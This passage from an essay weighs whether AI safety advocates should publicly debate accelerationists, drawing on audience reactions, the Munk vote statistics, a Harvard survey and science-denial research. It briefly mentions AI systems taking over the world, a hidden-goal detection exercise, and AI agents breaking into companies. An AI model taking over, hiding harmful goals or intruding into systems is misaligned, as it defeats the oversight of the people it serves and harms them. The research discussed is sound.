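Alexander replied that Plan C was not his first choice. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments, and after that a pause among the most safety-minded companies. This answers the charge that he wants a race, but Buterin's difficulty remains. The companies have to build their lead now, before anyone knows whether governments will agree, and building it speeds up the race.

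Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, but he admits that the company has more influence on others when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, asks how far the labs' plans amount to letting their own AIs take over the world for good reasons. The only alternative he knows of that is no worse is not building superintelligence.

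Buterin would distribute defensive tools widely, and he sympathises with Chinese and other laboratories that publish their weights. He also suggested physically splitting a model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no organisation would hold the complete set. This might avoid both a monopoly and a public release, since each country could presumably stop the model by withdrawing its part. But the governments would first have to trust each other enough to set this up, and lack of trust is also the main obstacle to a pause.

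### Which of these disagreements could evidence settle?

Evidence could settle several practical disputes. Researchers can compare how quickly owners repair the flaws AI finds with how quickly criminals exploit them. If repairs stayed ahead even after an equally capable open model came out, the case for open weights would be much stronger. In biology, researchers can test how much a model helps novices with harmless versions of the difficult steps, since nobody can safely run the full experiment.

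Economists can test the claim that AI safety laws protect incumbents by comparing how many AI startups appear in places with and without such laws. Governments could try inspecting each other's data centres before agreeing to any pause. Researchers could study whether extra time makes AI safer by having one team hide a harmful goal in a model and another team try to find it. If detection improved quickly each year, Amodei's estimate of the time needed would look more plausible than Lifland's.

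Nobody can learn from such tests how China would respond to a real offer, or whether a government would give up emergency powers over AI once it had them. History gives some guidance, but people would have to act before they knew either answer.

Other disagreements are about values. Suppose strict central control lowered the chance of human extinction by five percentage points and raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by four. Someone who thinks both outcomes are equally bad should support the policy, but anyone who thinks dictatorship is twice as bad should oppose it. Someone like Hotz, who would rather die than accept tyranny, could agree with a safety advocate about every probability and still reject the policy.

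## Who won, according to the audiences?

Viewers disagree about who won these debates partly because they mean different things by winning. A speaker can have the better arguments and still change fewer minds, or gain followers only among people who already agreed. Most of the evidence comes from what viewers chose to write afterwards, and people who review a three-hour debate are not typical viewers. The organisers of two events surveyed their audiences before and after, which is better evidence, but no e/acc speaker took part in either event.

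### Verdon and Leahy

The fullest written verdicts on the 2024 debate come from LessWrong. The critic who accused Leahy of assuming what was in dispute claimed to be between the two camps and had hoped to hear new reasons not to develop AI at full speed. This critic thought both men did badly, Leahy more so, and suspected him of wanting an easy win and a chance to make Verdon look evil. The critic's view of AI risk did not change, but the critic became more sceptical of people who treat Leahy as an authority.

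One of Leahy's defenders answered that he was "just correct about everything he said, full stop". In the defender's view, Leahy had spent hours looking for cruxes while Verdon evaded him, and the moderator should have stepped in. The defender already knew Leahy's arguments, which would certainly have made the disorderly conversation easier to follow, and conceded that this might have been a source of bias.

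A third viewer thought that Verdon "won the debate, even though his arguments sucked", but still disagreed with him. In so hostile a debate, this viewer argued, each speaker is showing the audience why the other would make a bad ally, and Verdon did this far better. The defender asked for evidence and doubted that YouTube comments from Verdon's fans showed how a neutral person would react. The third viewer replied that neutral people hardly mattered, and that the people to worry about were technically skilled and close to joining e/acc.

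Mowshowitz called the debate between Leahy and Verdon a good discussion and thought it was fair, because the moderator mostly stayed out of the way. He was glad they spent most of it on Verdon's views, since Leahy's were already clear.

E/acc supporters left much less evidence of who they thought won. The movement's founders had avoided long written arguments from the start, and their admirers mostly reacted in short comments and posts. The people who questioned Verdon in an X Space the next day wanted to hear more about his ideas, but that is weak evidence of how they judged the debate. Viewers who had never heard of either man would be the best judges, but they rarely write reviews.

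The critic, the defender and the third viewer each gave a different verdict, but none of them reported changing their mind about AI itself. The defender said that Verdon had "utterly failed to move me". The critic suspected that Leahy's performance pleased people who already agreed with him and would persuade nobody else.

### Hotz and Yudkowsky

The 2023 debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky changed at least one viewer's mind. A LessWrong reader who had expected human-level AI within one to three years came to agree with Hotz by the end and moved their forecast closer to ten years, persuaded by something said after the first hour. This was a real but limited success for Hotz, because Yudkowsky had argued that his conclusion, that AI would kill everyone, did not depend on when it arrived.

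Another LessWrong writer, who took notes throughout, thought the first half went well but the second deteriorated once Hotz reached questions he had not prepared for, especially about whether machines would cooperate. The writer thought Yudkowsky's answers mostly held up, and that when one did not, Hotz tended to change the subject instead of challenging it. But the writer also thought many viewers found it hard to believe Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligent machines would cooperate with each other and not with people, which his case did not need.

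Miessler rejected Hotz's main argument, that people have time. The only way he could see Yudkowsky being wrong was if the danger built up gradually and gave people early versions of the problem to learn from. That is close to what Hotz had argued, so Miessler's verdict was less one-sided than it sounds. He enjoyed the debate but wanted people to collect the points and counterpoints in a shared online repository, so that new debaters would not have to start again. A viewer complained in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the two men had spent a long time discussing the strategies of superhuman machines after agreeing that people could not predict them.

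Some viewers awarded points for bad reasons. One awarded Yudkowsky the point on the brain's energy efficiency because nerve signals travel much more slowly than electricity. Another pointed out that the limit in question concerns energy, not speed. Yudkowsky was probably closer to the truth on that point, but the first viewer's reasoning did not show it. The first viewer also sided with Hotz overall, so even a careful count of points would not have predicted the final verdict.

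Traders on Manifold, a forecasting site unrelated to Steve Hsu's podcast, gave a 22% chance of a yes to the question *Will Eliezer Yudkowsky talk like a normal person before 2030?* Its creator cites Yudkowsky's debate with the streamer Destiny, who used common words and short descriptions. Yudkowsky used specialist terms that Destiny did not always understand, and gave long answers that made people think he was dodging. Viewers of the Leahy debate had accused Verdon of dodging too, and in both debates it would have been hard to tell an evasive speaker from an unclear one. The market does not measure who won. A market on that question would need a judge to settle it, so traders would be forecasting the judge's opinion.

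### The Munk Debate vote

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, ask the audience to vote before and after each debate, and the side that gains votes wins. The motion in Toronto on 22 June 2023 was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

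Neither LeCun nor Mitchell belonged to e/acc. LeCun shared the movement's enthusiasm for open-source AI and its worry that caution stifles innovation, but he based his case on the belief that people would not be stupid enough to build AI they could not control. Mitchell did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future, and complained that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. An accelerationist who expects superintelligence soon and welcomes it would disagree with Mitchell roughly as much as with Bengio.

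| Vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| Shown in the hall at the end | 61% | 39% |
| Final published result | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists this as a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. They won under the series' rules, although nearly two thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. The swing was small compared with the median of six points across the 33 Munk debates with a published swing from 2008 to November 2026.

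The second vote was unreliable. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) recounts that the voting system broke down in the hall, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email. He did not know how many had replied. One of his readers suspected that the 61% shown in the hall came from a system fault or a small sample. The moderator also asked for a show of hands and apparently saw no clear majority, and von Wendt counted almost a tie among the people visible behind the stage. The organisers had also misreported a result in 2018, when they announced that Steve Bannon had won over the audience, then corrected the result to no change.

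Von Wendt thought Bengio and Tegmark had much the stronger case, but admitted that he was heavily biased. He speculated that LeCun gained from sitting next to Mitchell, who dismissed the danger so completely that LeCun looked moderate. Her arguments were also familiar, such as that people have always feared new technology, whereas Bengio and Tegmark had to explain ideas that were new to most of the audience. A podcast commentary strongly agreed with Mitchell and found that Bengio relied on speculation about future systems.

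Even a sympathetic reviewer can misreport a debate. Von Wendt at first wrote that Bengio put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

One reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but moved towards Bengio, mostly because he already knew and agreed with everything LeCun and Mitchell said. If he had voted, he could have counted as a gain for Bengio's team, even though he thought it had lost.

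### What can a three-point swing show?

The vote totals show a three-point swing, not how many people changed their minds, although Munk Debates (2023) introduced a news article about the vote by saying that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. Suppose 1,000 people voted both times, 670 for the motion before the debate and 640 after it. Perhaps 30 people (3%) switched to LeCun and Mitchell and nobody switched the other way. But 180 may have switched to LeCun and Mitchell while 150 switched to Bengio and Tegmark, which would mean 33% changed sides. At most, 360 supporters and all 330 opponents could have switched, or 69% of the voters.

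Chance could easily explain some of these cases but not others. If 30 people switch sides and each is equally likely to go either way, the odds against all of them moving in the same direction are more than 500 million to one. If 330 people switch, chance will produce a gap of 30 or more between the numbers moving each way about one time in ten.

The more popular side also has more supporters to lose. If the debate only confused people, so that one voter in ten on each side switched, the motion would lose 67 of its 670 supporters and win over 33 of its 330 opponents. It would finish with 636 votes, or 64%, which matches the published result, without either team having argued better. One of von Wendt's readers made a similar guess, writing that people without strong opinions probably drift towards an even split after hearing two teams that sound equally clever.

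Voting by email creates a further problem, because the result can shift even if nobody changes their mind. If half of the motion's supporters reply to the email and 57% of its opponents do, the count is 335 to 188, which is again 64% to 36%.

The vote is therefore very weak evidence that LeCun and Mitchell persuaded anyone. It is better evidence that neither team converted most of the audience, although 92% had said beforehand that they were willing to change their minds. A large shift in one direction would have shown up in the totals unless the email replies were badly skewed.

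### A Harvard audience in 2026

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by matching each person's two answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did this at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values well because they learn from human writing. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

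In the surveys, people chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
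| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person new to the subject | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the effect. Most people gave the same answer twice, and the median jumped because the middle answer moved from one 20-point range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times as likely if each person had an 83% chance of raising their answer (the observed proportion) as if raising and lowering were equally likely. This all but rules out chance, but people may have been polite to a speaker they had just heard, or those who stayed for the second survey may have differed from those who did not. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. Only two of the ten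 experts changed their answer.

Soares faced a questioner, whereas an opponent such as Verdon would also have tried to win over the audience. The result therefore doesn't show how the same people would have reacted to a debate. But the newcomers moved most, which fits the Munk reader who shifted towards Bengio because the other side told him nothing new. Perhaps audiences move towards arguments they have not heard before, which could also explain the Munk vote, if it reflects a real change. Another of von Wendt's readers pointed out that by June 2023 the press had covered warnings about AI in far more detail than the replies to them, so the sceptics' case would have been newer to the Toronto audience.

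### Public opinion and followers

People who attend an event about AI risk don't represent the public well. Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the sentence that the heads of the leading laboratories had signed in May 2023. Before the talk, 93% of their respondents agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates who were asked about the same sentence in a 2024 survey. The undergraduates differed in age and answered earlier, but a gap of about 53 points at one university suggests that people who come to such a talk are mostly worried already.

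Concern about AI was widespread before the best-known debates. In July 2023, before Hotz had debated Yudkowsky and while Verdon was still anonymous, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence. AI researchers were less alarmed. In 2023, their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

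These polls do not show a trend, since each surveyed a different group. The drop from 70% among voters in 2023 to 40% among Harvard students in 2024 could come entirely from the difference between the two groups, rather than from e/acc winning people over. Pollsters can detect a change only by asking similar samples the same question more than once.

Even a clear change in opinion after 2023 would not show that the debates caused it. People also had ChatGPT on their phones, and in 2026 they read that AI agents had broken into other companies and that the heads of several laboratories wanted to slow down. Such news reaches many people who will never listen to a three-hour debate between Verdon and Leahy.

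A debater can also gain followers even if the audience as a whole moves towards his opponent. If 100,000 people watched Verdon debate Leahy, for example, 2,000 might join e/acc while 5,000 others became more worried about AI. The viewer who feared Verdon's appeal to skilled engineers would care about the 2,000, while a politician would care more about the 5,000.

When that viewer raised the danger, Leahy's defender asked how big e/acc was and whether it was growing. Counting Verdon's followers on X before and after the debate would not have answered those questions. Forbes had revealed his name two months earlier and Fridman had interviewed him a few weeks after that, so new followers in February 2024 could have come from the article or the interview.

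## Should AI safety advocates debate accelerationists in public?

AI safety advocates have to decide whether to debate accelerationists without knowing whether earlier debates helped their own side or e/acc. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant thought safety advocates should mostly ignore e/acc because its arguments were unusually bad and its members had little political or social power. Another replied that the chief executive of Notion, a software company, and the president of Y Combinator, a startup investor, now identified as e/acc. This person wrote that ignoring the movement might slow its growth, but also left it free to win over people who might have listened to a good counterargument.

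The first participant still wanted effective altruists to engage with other kinds of accelerationists. That distinction became hard to make after Andreessen put e/acc in his profile, since his firm went on to influence American AI policy.

### What Shapira and Leahy want from debates

Liron Shapira started his podcast, Doom Debates, in mid-2024 because he thought false claims were going unanswered. In *Why I Started Doom Debates* (2026), a talk to people who make videos about AI safety, he said he kept hearing guests such as Andreessen dismiss the danger by saying AI is just maths, without the host objecting. He had no platform to reply from. Verdon's interviews support his complaint, since even Fridman let Verdon say without evidence that effective altruists had controlled OpenAI's board.

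Shapira also wants prominent people to answer for what they say. He will consider the show a success when they expect a challenge wherever they promote their views and find it awkward to ignore his invitations. He puts the show at about 1% of where it needs to be. Later in 2026, he reported in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* that people watched the show on YouTube for more than 20,000 hours a month. He estimated that people spent about 25 times as long on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

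His third reason is that nobody understands a guest's position well until someone has challenged it. Leahy said much the same on X after debating Verdon, writing that finding out which points could change an opponent's mind is "the core of understanding the other and hopefully changing minds". Leahy's questions got Verdon to accept that people might be right to ban some technologies, a concession missing from e/acc's slogans.

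A debate can also reach engineers who will never read a paper on alignment. Shapira hopes to bring ideas from research organisations to a larger public, but his viewers are 96% male, which he attributes to the communities where worry about AI began. He has also noticed that alarming posts spread widely when ChatGPT was new but no longer do, because people on X have made up their minds. At the Harvard event in March 2026, newcomers to the subject changed their views the most. If that holds elsewhere, the most valuable audience is people who have not chosen a side, and few of them are likely to follow a podcast about AI doom.

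### The $10,000 debate

In spring 2026 an anonymous X user known as 47F, after the start of his username, put $10,000 in escrow for Yudkowsky to debate him. Shapira (2026), in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, explained that Yudkowsky did not need the money but wanted strangers to have a way to show they were serious. Yudkowsky only had to turn up to be paid. Shapira agreed to host the debate on his personal channel, and 47F publicly predicted that he would refuse to release the recording.

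*Please be serious*, an essay posted on the effective altruists' forum, describes a debate between Yudkowsky, who wore a steampunk costume, and 47F, who was billed as the director of an AI laboratory. 47F interrupted, shouted and swore until the debate was a mess. The author thought Yudkowsky may have seemed sane by comparison, but agreed with 47F that accepting the challenge may have been a mistake. Respected people choose carefully whom they appear with, the author argued, because a farce damages their reputation and that of their whole field. The author praised Yudkowsky's work on AI safety and begged him to keep writing but stop appearing in public.

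The essay offers little evidence of this harm. It cites a poll on a forum for Sam Harris followers, in which 300 of 571 respondents said people should not take Yudkowsky seriously. The respondents were self-selected, and the poll did not compare opinions before and after a debate.

Bad manners may also matter less than the author feared. Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, ran four experiments with 3,226 Americans on social media arguments about vaccines and genetically modified food. Hostility had at most a small effect on how persuasive either side was. But a hostile speaker could still lose the respect of journalists and officials, which was closer to the author's worry.

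The payment was a poor test of seriousness. It showed that 47F had money and wanted the debate, but not that he had an argument worth hearing or would let Yudkowsky speak without interrupting him. The two men could have made the payment conditional on keeping to agreed speaking times. Few people had heard of 47F, so he also had much more to gain from the debate than Yudkowsky did. The objection that a debate lends status to the lesser-known speaker applies less to Leahy's decision to debate Verdon, because Verdon had appeared on one of the world's best-known podcasts five weeks earlier.

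### The objections after Verdon and Leahy's debate

One LessWrong reader feared that safety advocates were being drawn into a culture war with e/acc, mainly on Twitter, and that it would damage their thinking and perhaps future AI policy. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum gives some support to this fear. After fairly complaining that e/acc speakers treat what the universe does as a guide to what people should do, the commenter called their philosophy "weak and cowardly and definitely not masculine". The LessWrong reader wrote that safety advocates should keep their standards high in public and correct bad arguments from their own side as readily as those from the other, but did not propose that they stay silent.

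Someone else thought meaningful exchange on Twitter was impossible and wanted only calm, polished speakers to represent AI safety. They cited as evidence the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a scientist loses her temper on television and helps to doom the world. Another reader objected that people should learn from real cases, not fiction.

*How do you argue with a science denial meme?* (Little and Sulik, 2025) studied answers to the question "why are there still monkeys?", which opponents of evolution like to ask. Participants, including people who deny evolution, rated plain explanations as clearer and more persuasive than joking analogies built like the original meme. The study measured ratings, not changes of belief, but it suggests that safety advocates replying on X gain little by copying the style of the Beff Jezos account.

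Several viewers complained that live debate rewards fluent speakers over accurate ones. One called Verdon a world-class propagandist and said that carefully searching for cruxes would not work against him. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares asked people to rate, from one to five, their confidence in their estimates of the risk. Confidence rose by 0.3 points on average, but by 0.8 among people who had known only a little about the subject. This makes the complaint more worrying, because if an hour with a good speaker can make newcomers more certain as well as more worried, an hour with a good accelerationist might also make them more certain while reducing their worry.

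The viewer who complained about propaganda wanted Leahy to stop debating until someone better qualified could take over, and suggested Yoshua Bengio, an experienced professor. Leahy's defender asked who else was available, whether Verdon would have agreed to face them, and how Leahy could improve without practice. The viewer could not name anyone else, doubted that Bengio would accept, and suggested that Leahy practise against friends who imitated Verdon's style.

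Bengio had already debated the subject in Toronto, where his side lost three points in the audience vote. A commenter on *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* thought that he and Tegmark had made a vague, watered-down case in trying not to sound panicked. Scientific standing evidently doesn't make someone a good debater. Shapira, who has no such standing, debated George Hotz a couple of weeks after Yudkowsky did, and says some viewers thought he did better than Yudkowsky. He is hardly neutral about his own performance, but their praise encouraged him to start the show.

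Another reader argued that people forming a view learn more from writing, and that debates meant to persuade others make the public conversation more hostile. The reply was that the conversation was already hostile, so someone had to defend honest argument within it. Both can be right. Writing is better for readers who will take the time to read it, but Verdon's admirers mostly listen to podcasts and scroll through X.

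Mowshowitz took 80 timestamped notes on the debate and wrote that he was glad he had done it once but saw "no need to ever do it again". He listed questions from the debate that he would happily keep discussing. But he had watched Verdon make real arguments for nearly three hours and then go back to insults on X, so he could reasonably doubt that another long set of notes would be worth the work.

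### What happens when nobody answers a science denier

Doctors and climate scientists face a similar choice when a broadcaster invites them to appear with someone who rejects the evidence. In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six online experiments on the subject, with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States. In five, participants heard or read a discussion in which a speaker attacked a vaccine against an invented disease, and the other was about climate change.

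The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. In one, nobody answered the denier. In the others, an advocate for science gave the facts, exposed the denier's rhetorical technique, or did both. To expose a technique, the advocate might point out that the denier was demanding a vaccine that is 100% safe, which no medical product can be. Before and after the debate, participants reported their attitude to vaccination (or climate action) and their intention to act.

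The table gives the results in standard deviations. A difference of 0.5 means the average person in one group scored higher than about 69% of the other group.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion compared with before, all groups together | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| An advocate present, compared with absent | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| Advocate gives the facts, compared with not | +0.21 | +0.33 |
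| Advocate exposes the technique, compared with not | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Both methods, compared with one | +0.14 | +0.09 |

The result in the last row could be due to chance, so an advocate who is good at one method doesn't need to learn the other. Answering the denier did not backfire, even among American conservatives and people who distrusted vaccines. These groups were the most easily influenced by the denier and tended to benefit most from the reply. But in most of the experiments, the audience ended up less favourable to vaccination than it began, even when an advocate replied. So although Schmid and Betsch advise advocates to turn up, they recommend refusing if that would cancel the debate.

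Given that exception, it helps safety advocates to ask whether the accelerationist would reach this audience anyway. Verdon would have, since he appeared on Bankless six days after he debated Leahy. 47F probably would not have found a large audience without Yudkowsky. The size of the audience matters too. Suppose an accelerationist speaking alone persuades 5% of 100,000 listeners, while an opponent would cut this to 3% but raise the audience to 200,000. The accelerationist then gains 6,000 supporters instead of 5,000, so the opponent has to win over more than 1,000 people to come out ahead.

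Hosts can help as well. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) had 887 people watch mock television discussions about an invented disease. Inviting five scientists and one denier instead of three of each made no detectable difference. It did help to warn viewers beforehand that equal time can make two sides look equally well supported. They tested the warning on university students, who may be unusually good at using it.

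European health officials give similar advice. According to *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake*, the World Health Organization advises answering vocal vaccine deniers with facts or by exposing their technique, but avoiding giving them centre stage.

### Why AI may be different

All this research relies on the experimenters knowing which side is right. Nearly every specialist agrees that vaccines work, but AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, as the spread of their estimates in the 2023 survey showed. A host who warned viewers about false balance would have to say which side deserved less time, and accelerationists and safety advocates would each say it was the other.

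Schmid and Betsch distinguish a sceptic, who changes position when the data require it, from a denier, who accepts only evidence that confirms what he already believes. Doubting that AI will kill everyone doesn't make someone a denier by this definition. Some accelerationists bring a similar charge against safety advocates. The title of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) suggests that no evidence could refute their critics. One reader replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence, and that Yudkowsky had described this mistake years earlier.

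Exposing an opponent's technique would also be harder in a live debate than in the experiments, where the denier read from a script and could not interrupt, change the subject or respond with a better argument. Verdon and Leahy both complained of "bait and switch" during their debate, and a viewer new to the subject could not easily have told who was right. Many people who watch Verdon already admire or dislike him, whereas the participants had no loyalties because the disease was fictional. The researchers also measured participants' views immediately afterwards.

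The research therefore gives safety advocates some reason to think that staying silent hurts their cause when the other side will speak anyway, and that replying rarely backfires. They can't tell from it how large either effect would be for AI. Accelerationists could use the same research to justify answering Yudkowsky.

### Why accelerationists accept or decline

Famous people have little reason to face a hostile host. Andreessen's firm publishes its own podcasts, and other hosts are happy to have him. Shapira has said he wants Andreessen and the investor David Sacks on his show, but neither has appeared yet. Neither Sam Altman nor Dario Amodei answered his public invitation. Amodei shares many of Shapira's worries, so accelerationists are not the only ones who decline.

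Verdon has accepted debates more often than most, although he has not debated Shapira since 2023. One viewer of the Leahy debate suspected that Verdon would not have agreed to it unless he expected to win. That may be true, as it is of most people who volunteer for debates. A debate also lets Verdon reach his opponent's followers.

People who work on AI sometimes accept invitations to debate because they want to have the argument. *Doom Debates!* lists a two-hour debate in May 2026 with Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher who wants to build AGI faster. Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, wrote that they wanted to engage with people who say their work will destroy the world. They complained that "there is no standard argument to respond to", and no single text that unites the AI safety community. The complaint is partly fair, since advocates who fear misuse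 and advocates who fear a takeover need different answers. Advocates could avoid this problem by naming one text in the invitation, such as the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on which Soares based his Harvard talk.

### Formats that might work better

**Agreed claims.** In their debate, Hotz and Yudkowsky never settled what each had to show. At a conference in June 2026, Shapira avoided this problem by defending three claims separately: superintelligence will arrive soon, we will fail to align it, and it will be dangerous even if we align it. Challengers argued with him one at a time, and the audience voted on when to replace them. Separating the claims makes it easier to see what a challenger has to refute. If the third claim is true, Shapira does not need the second, so a challenger must refute either the first claim or both of the others. The voting is a weaker idea, because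 the audience may remove a challenger for being dull just before they make a good point.

In April 2026 the podcaster Liv Boeree published a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, and Dean Ball, who had worked on the White House's AI policy. According to Boeree's *Anti-Debate* (2026), they first debated whether government should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market. Each then made the best case he could for the other's view and attacked his own, before they looked for solutions together. This format would suit a debate with Verdon, because a speaker can't attack his own position without saying what it is. The format depends on both people taking part honestly, and 47F would probably have wrecked it.

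Organisers can make smaller changes too. DiResta, in *No Clapping Allowed*, describes a debate about free speech on social media in which each speaker had to finish by answering "So what? Now what?" Buterin and Verdon might have answered the same question in their short closing arguments by saying what would make them slow down. AI has also made fact-checking easy. 47F repeatedly told his audience to check points with an AI, and one viewer had Claude check a transcript of the whole debate. A host could run a similar check during a break and put the results to both speakers.

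Written exchanges prevent interruptions and let readers compare a debater's bold claims with his modest ones, but they reach a smaller audience. To reach more people, opponents could write first and then record a conversation about the two or three points they could not resolve. Researchers could also test which arguments work in print. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts each received one of four texts at random, including a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. The same method would show whether people learn more from a debate or from its transcript.

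When people decline to come on his show, Shapira publishes a response to what they have said elsewhere, as he did when Ben Horowitz compared open-source AI with nuclear proliferation. This lets him answer their claims without giving them a platform. One person whose podcast he had criticized in detail recommended the critique to others. But many listeners to the original podcast will never hear the reply.

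The Society Library, which collects arguments on disputed subjects, made an argument map of the debate between Verdon and Leahy. Its head, Joyce, says in *Bridging to the Gap to the Security Field @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* that it extracts the arguments, claims and evidence from each perspective and breaks the arguments down into the steps that lead to a conclusion.

Scott Alexander doubts that such projects can improve debate. He writes in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* that he has seen a dozen fail and always refuses to fund them, because real disputes almost never break down into premises and conclusions that a sceptic can attack one by one. Joyce replies in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* that he is judging the whole method by apps that promise to reconcile angry strangers on Twitter. She says the maps have a different purpose. Her organisation's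 motto, from Benjamin Franklin, calls for inquiry "without fondness for dispute or desire of victory".

The Leahy debate gives each of them some support. A map can help someone find the arguments in the nearly three-hour debate without listening to all of it. But Verdon held both a modest and a bold version of several claims, and someone reading a map that records both would still have to ask him which one he would defend.

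Some debaters stake money on the verdict, which gives them a reason to prepare and to avoid claims they can't support. The index entry *Peter Miller* records that Miller, a commenter on Alexander's blog, took up a $100,000 challenge over whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. That question concerns the past, so judges can weigh existing evidence. No judge could decide today whether AI will kill everyone, but one could rule on a narrower motion, such as whether the safety measures AI laboratories used in 2026 would have caught a given kind of failure. Both sides would need to trust the judges, and they would find it hard to agree on an expert whose views on AI risk are well known.

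The Forecasting Research Institute's study showed that opponents who work together for weeks can learn to state each other's arguments well and still disagree. Without an audience, the participants weren't performing, but only they learned from the exchange. A public debate could borrow from the study by asking both speakers to write down forecasts for the next two years before they begin. The host could then invite them back to compare the forecasts with what happened.

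Some people already bet informally on whose views about AI will hold up. A participant in one online discussion had bet Kokotajlo, at 8 to 1 odds, that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than his previous forecast. The same person offered an opponent another bet, in which the three smartest AIs available in 2035 would read everything the two had written about AI in 2026 and decide who had been more confused and overconfident. Expecting such a review might make people argue more carefully now, but only if they trust the AIs of 2035 to judge honestly, which many safety advocates doubt.
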